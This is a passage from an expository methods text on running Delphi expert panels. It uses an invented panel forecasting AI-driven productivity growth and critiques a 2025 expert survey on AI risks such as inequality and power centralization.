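Anthropic's scenarios would not work as conditions here because they already include adoption and growth. Asking how fast productivity will grow if GDP grows by 15% a year would mostly invite panellists to repeat the assumption.

The facilitator can also check a panellist's conditional answers against their overall one, because the overall median has to lie between the lowest and highest of the medians for the three scenarios. Someone who answers 1.6%, 2.0% and 3.0% for the scenarios but 3.4% overall has made a mistake or is thinking of a case that the scenarios leave out, and the facilitator should ask which.

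### What the rewriting loses

The new question can be scored, but the answers no longer show how much panellists expect AI to contribute. Suppose one panellist expects productivity to grow by 1.2% a year without AI and thinks AI will add 1 percentage point, while another expects 2% without AI and thinks AI will add 0.2 points. Both answer 2.2%, although the first panellist's estimate of AI's contribution is five times the second's.

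The scenarios recover part of this information. A panellist who gives 1.6% for slow AI and 3.0% for fast AI evidently thinks capability matters a great deal. But the 1.4-point difference may also reflect other factors, since a world with fast AI might have more investment or different policies. Only one scenario can happen, so the forecasts for the other two will never be scored. The facilitator can still ask panellists how many points of growth they attribute to AI, provided the answers are reported as opinions that nobody can check.

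Productivity is also only part of what people want to know. Output per hour can rise because firms dismiss their least productive workers, and it doesn't measure who receives the extra income. Forecasts of employment and inequality need separate questions with their own published statistics.

Rowe and Wright recommend clear, short definitions and balanced framing, without emotive terms or irrelevant information. An introduction about "the AI revolution now under way" would push answers up, while a reminder of how long computers took to raise productivity would push them down. Past growth is relevant, and the managers may not know it, but if they are given only a historical average, they could all anchor on it and adjust only slightly. The facilitator can instead give them the whole yearly series without comment.

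Before the first round, a few people outside the panel should read the questionnaire and explain each question in their own words. The facilitator may discover that some of them count warehouse robots as AI and others don't. After forecasting begins, the wording has to stay fixed. If the facilitator does change a question, as Gordon and Helmer did with their IQ question, the next round has to count as a new first forecast for that question.

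### From open answers to rated items

In many Delphi studies the first questionnaire contains only open questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked four, including which questions researchers should prioritise and which topics they neglect, and did not limit the length of answers. Four facilitators removed duplicates, linked common themes and sent the summary back for comment. Participants who had completed the first round then rated each item on the resulting lists from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

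The productivity panel also answers an open question: "What could make growth much faster or slower than your median, and why?" Panellists give their numerical forecasts in the same questionnaire, before seeing each other's answers, because the facilitator will need these initial forecasts to judge whether feedback changed anything.

The facilitator then merges the open answers into items. Some of the invented replies might become the following:

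| What panellists wrote | Item for rating |
|---|---|
| "Companies buy the tools and carry on as before." "Redesigning the work takes years." | Most large firms take more than five years to reorganise work around AI |
| "Our lawyers stop half the projects." | Legal liability keeps firms from using AI without human review |
| "AI will speed up AI research." "Progress won't stay on the old trend." | AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors |
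| "Spending moves to care, where AI helps least." | A growing share of spending goes to services in which AI saves little labour |

If the facilitator had combined the first two rows as "slow adoption", the manager who wrote about lawyers could reasonably have objected. A change in the law could remove that obstacle quickly, while reorganising a firm takes years whatever the law permits. Okoli and Pawlowski therefore return the merged list with an exact copy of each expert's original answers, so that panellists can correct any misreading and suggest further items.

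For each item, panellists rate how likely it is to be true by 2031 and how much it would change productivity growth if it were. A single importance rating would mix the two, so an unlikely event with a large effect could receive the same score as a likely event with a small one.

### The feedback sheet

Before the second round, every panellist receives a sheet like this one, for an invented panellist whose forecast is well above the median.

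| Part of the sheet | Contents |
|---|---|
| The panel's 20 median forecasts, in % a year | Below 1.5: 2 people. 1.5 to 1.9: 6. 2.0 to 2.4: 5. 2.5 to 2.9: 3. 3.0 to 3.9: 2. 4.0 or more: 2 |
| Summary | Median 2.1, interquartile range 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Your answer | 10th percentile 1.6, median 3.5, 90th percentile 6.5 |
| Reasons for low forecasts | Firms need years to change how people work. As AI makes some services cheap, spending shifts to others that it barely affects. |
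| Reasons for high forecasts | AI that helps to build its successors could improve faster than past trends suggest. Once one firm cuts its costs, competitors have to follow. |
| Next step | Keep or revise your three percentiles. Explain your answer and name any reason that changed your mind. |

The distribution shows panellists the outlying forecasts that the summary leaves out. The upper end of the interquartile range is 2.7%, but two people expect at least 4%, and the rest of the panel ought to know that before judging their argument.

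Gordon and Helmer asked for explanations only from panellists whose answers fell outside a stated range. That gives those panellists extra work, which they can avoid by moving their answers towards the middle. It also means the majority doesn't have to defend its view. Rowe and Wright recommend feeding back the mean or median together with reasons from all panellists. The facilitator here asks everyone for a reason and attaches the full set to the sheet, with the arguments from both ends of the range on the front page.

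For ranking studies, Okoli and Pawlowski recommend telling panellists the panel's average rank for each item, their own earlier rank, the current level of consensus and a summary of the comments. The productivity sheet omits the level of consensus, because panellists take a label such as "weak agreement" as a hint that they ought to agree more. Okoli and Pawlowski also cite an experiment in which groups that saw one another's reasoning reached more consensus without becoming significantly more accurate.

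### The facilitator's influence and the limits of anonymity

A facilitator can unintentionally influence a panel through the order in which items are presented. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ordered their clusters of questions by how much the facilitators thought each had interested the participants, so panellists had some idea of the facilitators' impressions before they rated anything. Okoli and Pawlowski recommend listing items in random order when panellists choose among them.

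Two people can independently summarise the panellists' written reasons and then compare their drafts. It helps if one expects AI to have a large effect and the other expects a small one. Attaching the original comments lets panellists notice when a summary has weakened their argument.

The facilitator needs to edit the comments, though, to remove details that identify panellists while keeping their arguments. For example, half the economists on the panel would know who wrote "Our model puts the gain below 1% over ten years". The sheet also omits labels such as "AI researcher" because they would narrow the possible writers to four people, although readers would sometimes like to know whether a statement about AI capabilities comes from someone who works on them.

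The facilitator knows each panellist's identity. Okoli and Pawlowski consider this an advantage because researchers can ask follow-up questions and panellists can check the researchers' interpretation of their answers. The facilitator also needs names to return each person's earlier forecast. But an employee of an AI company might hesitate to give a low forecast to a facilitator paid by that company. Ideally, an assistant with no other part in the study keeps the list linking names to code numbers, and the person who writes the summaries sees only the codes.

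### Keeping the panel together

Guides disagree about how serious attrition is. Okoli and Pawlowski expect few dropouts among people who have personally promised to take part, while Speed and Metwally cite reports of losses above 90% in some studies. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, 12 of 15 participants completed the second round. The same rate would reduce the productivity panel from 20 to 16 in one round, and the panel would lose half its labour economists if two of the four dropouts came from that group.

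Which panellists leave can matter more than how many. Suppose the four with the highest forecasts, all at 3% or more, drop out because they are tired of explaining their answers, and nobody else changes an answer. In the example, the median falls from 2.1% to 1.95%, and the interquartile range narrows by 30%, from 1.7–2.7% to 1.65–2.35%. A reader would mistake the narrower range for growing agreement.

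The facilitator calculates changes between rounds only from people who answered both times, and checks whether those who left had given unusual forecasts. The facilitator should not replace them partway through, because a newcomer has no earlier answer to revise. Anyone who wants to leave is first asked whether their forecast has changed and why they are stopping.

Preventing dropouts is better than adjusting for them. Okoli and Pawlowski propose telling candidates the full commitment before they agree, which in their example is at most six questionnaires of about 15 minutes each, with three days to return each one. The productivity panel's questionnaires will take longer because they ask for three percentiles for the main question, three for each scenario and a page of ratings, so the panel needs fewer rounds or payment. The facilitator can also shorten later questionnaires by dropping items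 that hardly anyone considers important. Belton and colleagues' 2019 six-step guide to running a defensible Delphi study also lists preventing dropout among the things to plan for.

In 2024 Niederberger and colleagues published DELPHISTAR, a 38-item guideline for reporting Delphi studies, which they developed through their own Delphi study. Ninety-one experts completed the first round and 56 completed the third, so even specialists in the method lose panellists. Following such a guideline helps readers judge a panel's forecasts, though it does not make the forecasts better. For the productivity panel, the published record should include the number of people invited and lost in each group, the exact wording of the questions in every round, and the feedback panellists received.

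## Deciding when to stop

Once the productivity panel has read its feedback and answered again, the facilitator must decide whether to send another questionnaire. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* lists three ways a Delphi study can end: the panel reaches consensus, its answers become stable, or it completes a number of rounds fixed in advance. A panel can reach either consensus or stability without the other, though researchers often treat them as the same thing.

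A facilitator who looks only for consensus would stop some panels too early and keep questioning others until people gave in or left. Suppose 16 of 20 panellists expect growth above 2% in one round and, after reading the arguments, 16 expect growth below 2% in the next. Agreement is 80% both times, but the panel has changed its mind and may do so again. Another panel might split ten against ten in three consecutive rounds. Its answers are stable, and a fourth questionnaire probably won't bring the two sides together.

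Delphi participants seem to give in to the majority. In *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) had a class of transport planners rate nine planning goals over four rounds. Those who had moved to the majority's position by the third round were less satisfied with the process and found it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. These are only correlations, but they led Scheibe and colleagues to suspect that anonymity had let some participants give in "only on paper" while keeping their original views.

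### Measures of consensus

Four measures are common. The first three apply to ratings or numerical forecasts, and Kendall's W applies to rankings.

| Measure | Formula | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 100 × k/n, where k of the n panellists give the specified answer | 70% to 80% |
| Interquartile range | Q₃ − Q₁, the upper quartile minus the lower | At most 1 on a five-point scale, or 2 on a ten-point scale |
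| Coefficient of variation | s/x̄, the standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.5 or less is good, above 0.8 calls for another round |
| Kendall's W | 12S/[m²(r³ − r)], for m panellists ranking r items | 0.7 or more is strong |

None of these thresholds comes from a theory of how much agreement a forecast needs. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant et al., 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. Percentage agreement was the most common definition, with a median threshold of 75%. Researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of those. In the other 44, they could have decided what counted as agreement after seeing the answers.

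Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, also found no standard way to measure consensus. The criteria in his review include the facilitator's own impression, simple percentages and ranges, and many significance tests. Two studies can therefore both report consensus even though one panel agreed far more closely than the other.

Percentage agreement also depends on which answers count as the same. A panel divided over whether growth will be 1.5% or 2.5% may agree almost unanimously that it will be below 4%. And panellists can give the same number for incompatible reasons. One might answer 1.5% because they expect AI to stop improving, and another because they expect it to improve quickly but think firms will be slow to use it.

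Speed and Metwally call the usual percentage cutoffs for consensus arbitrary and also consider panelists' reasons. Their top category, strong consensus, requires at least 75% agreement and clearly shared justifications. If ratings differ but the comments show that everyone accepts the same conditions, they call it conditional consensus. This is more informative than a percentage alone, but it gives the facilitator more power, because the facilitator has to decide whether two written reasons are compatible.

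The interquartile range can miss a sizeable minority. If 16 panellists choose the second of five bands and four choose the top one, the range is zero even though a fifth of the panel disagrees with the rest.

The coefficient of variation uses every answer but depends on where the scale starts. A panel that expects 2% growth on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, has a coefficient of 0.35, which counts as good agreement. If the facilitator asks the same people how far growth will exceed 1.5%, the mean falls to 0.5 points while the standard deviation stays at 0.7. The coefficient rises to 1.4, which counts as poor agreement, although nobody's forecast has changed. The coefficient is therefore a bad choice for any quantity that could be close to zero, such as the number of points AI will add to growth.

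To calculate Kendall's W, the facilitator adds up the ranks each item received, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average to get S. Suppose four panellists rank three obstacles to AI adoption, and the totals are 5, 8 and 11. The average is 8, so S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and W is 12 × 18/(16 × 24), or 0.56. On the scale Schmidt proposed in 1997, that lies between moderate agreement (0.5) and strong agreement (0.7). If two panellists rank the obstacles in one order and the other two in reverse, all the totals are 8 and W is zero.

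Some researchers only require W to be statistically significant, which is a much weaker requirement. The test only checks whether the rankings could be random. With 20 people ranking five items, a W of about 0.12 is significant at the 5% level, which Schmidt would call very weak agreement.

### A panel that splits in two

All four measures describe a single round. To measure stability, Scheibe and colleagues compare how many panellists chose each answer in two successive rounds:

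change = ½ × Σ|bᵢ − aᵢ| / n

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of people who chose answer i in the earlier and later rounds, and n is the size of the panel. The sum is halved because it counts anyone who changes their answer twice, once for the answer they leave and once for the one they join. They treat the answers as stable if the change is less than 15%.

The next table applies this to the 20-person productivity panel, using new invented answers that are more divided than those on the earlier feedback sheet. The facilitator has sorted each panellist's median growth forecast into one of five bands. The quartiles and medians assume that answers are spread evenly within each band, and the coefficient of variation treats answers in the lowest band as 1% and those in the highest as 3%.

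| | First rating round | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.25% to 1.75% | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 1.75% to 2.25% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.25% to 2.75% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Above 2.75% | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Change from the previous round | – | 25% | 10% |
| Median | 1.92% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Interquartile range, in points | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

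Between the first two rounds, the counts differ by 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2. These differences add up to 10, and half of that is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Between the second and third rounds, the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the same calculation gives 2 out of 20, or 10%. That is below 15%, so the panel stops.

The panel has stopped without agreeing. Ten people expect growth below 1.75%, nine expect at least 2.25%, and one expects something in between. The median, 1.75%, is a poor summary of these forecasts because it is at the edge of the band that only one person chose. The mean, 2.0%, is worse because it is in the middle of that band.

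The median is also sensitive to single answers. If one member of the lower camp had moved from the second band to the fourth in the last round, the median would have been 2.25% instead of 1.75%. The difference between the camps matters because growth of 1.5% a year makes productivity 16% higher after a decade, while growth of 2.5% makes it 28% higher.

Meanwhile, the interquartile range has narrowed by almost a quarter, from 1.50 to 1.15 points, because panelists have left the extremes as well as the middle. Reporting only the median and this narrower range would make the panel appear to be converging on 1.75%. The coefficient of variation is below 0.5 in all three rounds, so by the usual threshold the panel had good agreement from the start. The interquartile range shows the remaining disagreement better if the facilitator measures it in bands, because it still spans two bands at the end,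 above the usual limit of one on a five-point scale.

Percentage agreement here depends on which statement the facilitator tests. Only 40% of the panel chose the most popular band, but 85% expect growth of no more than 2.75%, and 90% expect at least 1.25%. A facilitator who chose the statement after seeing the answers could announce a consensus on either of the last two.

Scheibe and colleagues designed their measure with such splits in mind. They warned that a consensus criterion could miss a deep division of opinion, and thought panellists' resistance to moving towards the group's central view deserved special attention. The facilitator should therefore publish the full distribution along with each camp's reasons. The conditional forecasts help to show whether the camps disagree about the technology, and so give the scenarios different probabilities, or about how the economy will respond,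 and so expect different growth in the same scenario.

Scheibe and colleagues based the 15% threshold on participants whose rating already matched the most common one, and who therefore had no obvious reason to change it. About 15% of these participants changed their rating anyway, so the researchers took that as the background level of change in a settled panel. They acknowledged that no statistical theory lay behind the figure. It comes from one class of 21 people who worked quickly through their rounds, with little written argument in the feedback. Economists with weeks to think might change their ratings less.

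On eight of the class's nine goals, the change fell below the threshold by the third round, though only narrowly on three. On the ninth, the change rose from 24% to 33%. The measure is also coarse for small panels. With 20 people, each net move adds five percentage points, so a third move is enough to fail the test.

### Tests that miss movement

Dajani, Sincoff and Talley (1979), in *Stability and agreement criteria for the termination of Delphi studies*, put the two ideas in order. The facilitator first checks whether the answers to a question are stable. If they aren't, the question goes to another round, however much agreement there seems to be. Only when they are stable does the facilitator describe the result, using one of five labels:

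- consensus, if everybody agrees
- majority, if more than half do
- bipolarity, if the panel is evenly divided between two positions
- plurality, if the largest group is less than half of the panel
- disagreement, if everyone holds a different view

This order makes sense because it lets a study finish with a well-described disagreement. The labels still need care because they depend on how the facilitator groups the answers. The productivity panel is close to bipolar if split into two sides, but it is a plurality if counted by single bands, the largest of which has eight people.

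Their test for stability is less convincing. They used chi-square, which compares the number of people giving each answer in each round with the numbers expected if the round made no difference. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) object in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* that this tests whether answers are independent of the round, not whether people gave consistent answers from one round to the next.

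In the productivity panel, chi-square for the first two rating rounds is 2.5, and it would have to exceed 9.5 to be significant at the 5% level. A facilitator relying on the test would therefore have stopped one round earlier, even though at least a quarter of the panel moved between those rounds. With the same percentages, a panel of 200 would have a chi-square of 25, which is clearly significant. The test can detect only very large movements in a small panel, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that opinion has stopped moving.

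Two of the chi-square test's assumptions also fail here. By a common rule of thumb, the expected counts should be at least five in most cells of the table, but eight of the ten are below five. The test also assumes that every answer comes from a different person, but these 40 answers come from 20 people who each answered twice. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, reject another test, the F-ratio of the variances in two rounds, for the same reason.

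Pairing each person's two answers deals with that problem but not with low statistical power. Kalaian and Kasim give a made-up example in which 11 experts rate an item from 1 to 5, twice. Ten of the 11 change their rating, six of them by two points or more, and the mean rises from 2.73 to 3.55. A paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.18, so they conclude that there was "little change" and that the item can be dropped. The change in the same data is 55% by Scheibe and colleagues' measure. Kalaian and Kasim recommend t-tests only for panels of at least 30.

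Movements in opposite directions partly cancelled each other in that example, and they can cancel completely. Suppose three economists on the productivity panel move from 1.5% to 2.5% after reading the managers' reasons, while three managers move the other way after reading the economists' reasons. Every band has the same number of people as before, so the measured change is zero, although six people have changed their minds. The formula gives the smallest share of the panel that could have moved. That share is 10% for the last two rounds of the example, but all 20 people could have switched bands and produced the same counts.

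For yes-or-no questions, Kalaian and Kasim suggest the McNemar test, which counts only the people who changed their answers. It has the same weakness, since the test statistic is zero if five people switch from yes to no and five from no to yes.

Whether changes in individual answers matter depends on the purpose of the study. Scheibe and colleagues preferred to follow the group because they wanted the group's opinion. Chaffin and Talley argued in 1980 that tracking individuals gives more information. For a forecast, the individual answers seem worth checking, because six people trading places suggests that panelists are still responding to the arguments, and the median might shift in the next round.

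Holey and colleagues tracked individuals with weighted kappa. It compares each person's answers in two rounds, gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 between two rounds means that every panellist repeated their answer. Holey and colleagues used kappa in a three-round study of 12 health-care students who ranked eight statements about teamwork, and it mostly rose over the rounds. But the statement that the group ranked first in every round had the lowest kappa between the first two rounds, at 0.31. When nearly everyone gives a similar answer, chance agreement is already high, so a few small changes lower kappa sharply. With 20 panellists, the facilitator can instead report how many moved to a different band and in which direction.

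Researchers also compare the coefficient of variation in two rounds and treat responses as stable if the difference is below 0.2. The productivity panel passes this test after its second rating round, with a difference of 0.05. Shah and Kalaian (2009), in *Which Is the Best Parametric Statistical Method For Analyzing Delphi Data?*, applied it to a survey about what engineering managers should learn, and all 76 topics passed, with a largest difference of 0.13. The test may just be lenient, because on a five-point scale the standard deviation must change a lot to move the coefficient by 0.2. Shah and Kalaian judged it the best of three methods because its results were the least skewed, but low skew doesn't show that a method can detect a change of opinion.

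### Changed questions and missing panellists

Any comparison between rounds assumes that the same people answered the same question. Holey and colleagues reworded some statements between rounds to bring the group closer together, so the questions were not all the same. The number of statements with any disagreement fell from seven to two over three rounds. Persuasion probably explains some of that drop, but some may have occurred because the reworded statements were easier to accept.

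Rewording a question between rounds can make opinion seem to shift. In a 1974 policy study, Jillson asked a panel on American drug policy whether marijuana should be legalised, and support fell from 42% in the first round to 32% in the second. The second questionnaire added a question on whether personal use should be decriminalised, which 81% supported. If Jillson had replaced the old question with the new one and treated them as the same, support would have seemed to nearly double. She compared only items that appeared in both rounds, and found no major shifts.

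Missing panellists distort the figures even if the wording stays fixed. In the study by Holey and colleagues, two of the 12 students skipped the second round, and seven of the remaining ten (70%) agreed with one statement. The two returned for the third round and disagreed with it, so agreement fell to seven out of 12 (58%). With a 70% threshold, the group would have reached consensus and then lost it, although seven people agreed in each round.

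Attrition can be mistaken for instability as well as for growing agreement. Suppose the three productivity panellists above 2.75% leave after the second rating round and the other 17 repeat their answers in the next. The top band falls from 15% of the panel to nothing and the other bands' shares rise by a total of 15 points, so the formula gives a change of 15%, even though the change among the 17 who answered both times is zero.

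### A fixed number of rounds or a rule based on results

Most studies avoid the problem by setting the number of rounds at the start. Of the studies Diamond and colleagues reviewed, 70 ended after a specified number of rounds, and reaching consensus was a factor in the decision to stop in only 23.

If the number of rounds is fixed, candidates know how much work they are agreeing to, and the facilitator can't end the study when the answers look most convenient. But the number may be wrong. Two rating rounds would have ended the productivity study while a quarter of the panel was still changing its answers.

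Research gives only rough guidance on the right number of rounds. *The Delphi Technique* (1986) reports a six-round experiment in which groups became stable after the fourth round. In 1973, Brockhoff ran five rounds with groups of German bank employees to check an earlier observation that results generally stop improving after four. He also allowed for the possibility that they get worse. Kalaian and Kasim say that three rounds are enough in most applications. But studies count rounds differently. Some researchers count a first questionnaire with only open questions, although it produces no ratings to compare, so three rounds may contain just one measurement of change.

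A stopping rule based on results lets the facilitator focus the panel's time where opinions are still changing. But if the facilitator checks for a consensus threshold after every round, the study can stop because of a chance fluctuation. For example, if the threshold is 75% and agreement drifts between 68% and 76%, the study will eventually stop and report consensus. A stability rule is less likely to cause this problem because a divided panel can meet it as easily as a united one, but little change in a single round could still be due to chance.

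For the productivity panel, a mixture of the two seems best. The facilitator promises two to four rating rounds and stops before the fourth only if the change among people who answered both of the latest two rounds is below 15%. Before stopping, the facilitator should also check that individual changes aren't cancelling each other out, and read the comments. Holey and colleagues found new themes in the third round for four of their eight statements, in some cases after the ratings had already converged, and argued that rounds should continue until participants have nothing more to say. That may be too much to ask of busy experts, but a strong new argument in the latest round is a good reason to run another if the limit allows.

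Kalaian and Kasim would drop each item as soon as its responses are stable. This keeps questionnaires short and works well when the items are unrelated. The growth forecasts are linked, so the facilitator should keep those questions together until all of them are stable. Otherwise, if the overall forecast is dropped first, panellists who later raise the probability of fast AI progress cannot raise their overall forecast to match.

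### When disagreement is the aim

A rule that continues the rounds until panellists agree would defeat the purpose of a policy Delphi, which is meant to map disagreement. In Jillson's drug-policy study, 70% of the panellists who rated themselves experts on policy said patients entering treatment should have to stay for a minimum time, while 77% of the other panellists said they should not. Another round of pressure to agree would have obscured this division, which was a useful result.

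Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to take part in their policy Delphi on European AI governance and received 22 answers in the first round and 19 in the second, from academics, think tanks, EU institutions and a few companies. In the second round they asked mostly new questions about specific policies, so they could not have decided when to stop by measuring how stable the answers were between rounds.

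The first questionnaire asked respondents to rate separately how likely and how desirable a development was. Strong instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade were rated desirable by 86% of respondents but likely by only 28%. In Gordon and Helmer's automation panel, the two ratings had risen and fallen together. The European panel evidently distinguished what it wanted from what it expected, which a single question about support would not have shown.

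Ojanen and colleagues still measured consensus, to sort their results. They added up the two neighbouring points on a five-point scale that held the most answers, and called the total high consensus above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. This method is generous because they chose the pair after the answers were in and could count the neutral point. For example, they reported high consensus on whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, where 41% thought this unlikely and 41% chose the neutral answer.

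The method may help explain why the researchers found more consensus, "or at least neutrality", than they had expected. Some disagreement appeared only in the comments. Respondents gave similar ratings of how dangerous AI would be, but some were thinking of harms to society in the next few years and others of a long-term threat to human survival. A stopping rule based only on the ratings would have counted them as agreeing.

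The choice of panel probably also hid some disagreement. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and only one of the 19 respondents came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues concede that the panel's makeup may have produced more faith in formal regulation. More rounds with the same panel would not have corrected that.

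## A three-round study of 272 experts on AI risks, including unemployment

The European governance panel ended with 19 respondents, whereas Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The core team works at the research group MIT FutureTech and at the University of Queensland in Australia. Panellists judged 24 kinds of harm that AI might do by 2030, of which "inequality & unemployment" and "power centralization" bear most directly on jobs and inequality.

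The results for these two items are not forecasts of GDP or the unemployment rate, because the questionnaire did not ask for estimates of growth, wages or the number of jobs. It also covered only harm, so a panellist who expected AI to make most people richer could not show that in the ratings.

### Who took part

Saeri and colleagues recruited through four channels:

- emails to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals
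- nominations by participants
- a public form on which people could nominate themselves
- approaches through professional networks

The researchers could track invitations only for the first two channels. They invited 826 people through these, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. If the 163 were counted the same way as the 272, about 109 panellists came through the other two channels. Nobody knows how many people saw those appeals and ignored them.

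Candidates could qualify with at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or a university post focused on AI governance or risk. They could also qualify with three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most panellists (84%) met both criteria. These requirements ensured that panellists knew the debate about AI's dangers, but they didn't require any knowledge of economics, and a labour economist who had never worked on AI would not have qualified. The published breakdown of the panel gives employers and regions but not academic disciplines, so it doesn't show how many economists took part.

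Panellists rated only the risks they said they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 66 for inequality and unemployment and 80 for power centralization. The average panellist claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks, based on the sum of the counts, so many of the 66 who rated inequality and unemployment were probably specialists in something else.

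Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is good retention for a Delphi study, and better than the DELPHISTAR guideline's developers achieved. Many panellists are named as co-authors of the paper, which may have given them a reason to stay.

### One hundred points, five levels of harm

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, much as Gordon and Helmer's panellists had done with time periods. The scale defined each level for ten types of harm, three of which appear below.

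| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
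| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, if a risk could cause several types of harm, panellists were to use the highest level that any one type reached, so an outcome counted as catastrophic even if only one type of harm reached the catastrophic level.

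Suppose a panellist puts 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. The panellist's probability of catastrophe is 15%, and their expected severity is (0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.40 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5), or 3.3 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues averaged these figures across everyone who rated the risk.

The averages are easy to misread. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, describes them as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but panellists spread their points across levels and did not have to choose one. A few high estimates can also pull an average well above the median. If 60 of the 66 raters had given catastrophe a 5% chance and the other six had given it 80%, the average would be about 12% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues say that panellists disagreed sharply about the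 probability of catastrophic outcomes, so medians would have been useful too.

Each panellist answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The forecasts are conditional, but the second condition is very loose. Saeri and colleagues kept its description brief because they feared that a precise figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They accept that panellists may have imagined different policies as a result.

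### The feedback between rounds

In the second and third rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and could read a summary of its comments, followed by the comments themselves without names. The supplement reproduces a third-round example about AI systems that pursue their own goals, with a paragraph labelled as an AI-generated summary above 12 comments in the panellists' own words. Including the original comments was a sensible safeguard, since at least one panellist quoted a line from that summary to dispute the view it reported.

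The researchers also pre-filled the questionnaire with each panellist's earlier answers. This saved time, as the questionnaire was very long, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it. An unchanged rating could mean that the panellist had considered the arguments and rejected them, or had clicked through without considering them.

Some panellists changed their minds. After reading the comments, one raised their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly", while another kept their earlier estimates of the harm from overreliance on AI. Saeri and colleagues chose such excerpts because they were clear, concrete and representative, so they can't show how common either response was.

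Saeri and colleagues do not report how far answers moved between rounds, either in the paper or in its supplements. They also don't explain why they chose three rounds, although they give reasons in the supplement for many other decisions, including the five-year horizon and the number of levels on the scale. They planned the three rounds in advance and did not use agreement or stability to decide when to stop. They considered criteria based on stability but thought them less transparent to report and harder for readers to interpret. That is a weak reason for leaving out any measure of change, because most readers would understand the percentage of panellists who changed an answer. Without such a measure, readers cannot tell from the paper whether the feedback had any effect, or whether the averages were still rising or falling in November. The researchers have made their data public, so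 others may be able to work this out.

### Results for the two economic risks

Panellists gave power centralization an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and 11% with pragmatic mitigations. The average for inequality and unemployment was also 11% with mitigations. Its business-as-usual figure appears only in a chart, but was evidently higher than 11%.

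The 95% confidence interval for the 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Saeri and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the panel's answers and measuring how much the average varies. The interval indicates how different the average might have been with another set of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that such experts, as a group, are too worried or too calm.

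The label "inequality & unemployment" is also misleading. The paper uses it as a short name, but panellists saw the full title, "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which does not mention unemployment. The accompanying description covered automated jobs, worse jobs and workers who become dependent on exploitative employers. A panellist who expected no rise in unemployment could therefore still give a high rating. Power centralization covered the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, and its description also mentioned growing inequality. The two risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together.

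The panellists' written comments help explain why they expected so much risk to remain after mitigation. One argued that inequality is deeply entrenched, and that AI may add to it by destroying jobs in some sectors while enriching the owners of AI systems. Another listed the workers most exposed and put clerical and customer-support staff near the top, because language models can replace many of their tasks and they have little bargaining power. Gig workers, who might face unstable hours and falling pay, were also near the top. A third panellist feared a slow loss of jobs that would shrink tax receipts and leave governments with huge deficits.

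Three panellists gave different accounts of the risk of power centralization. One thought the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means. Another expected very rich AI companies to put their spare money into property and other physical assets, pushing up prices until the public experienced the result as a cost-of-living crisis. A third described a much narrower outcome, in which the largest companies use their control of computing power to squeeze out new laboratories, whose investors lose between $100 million and $10 billion.

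Some of the reasoning was poor. One panellist justified a high rating by saying that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, had roughly quadrupled their share of the index in five years, to 38%. The ten largest already made up more than a quarter of it in 2020, so the rise was far smaller. Unless the facilitator or another panellist catches mistakes like this, anonymous feedback passes them on with the good arguments.

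Panellists also disagreed about who should deal with job losses. One compared AI developers to makers of solar cells, who are not held responsible for lost coal-mining jobs, and said the operators who adopt chatbots have the duty to protect call-centre workers. Because this disagreement is about values, better data on employment would not settle it.

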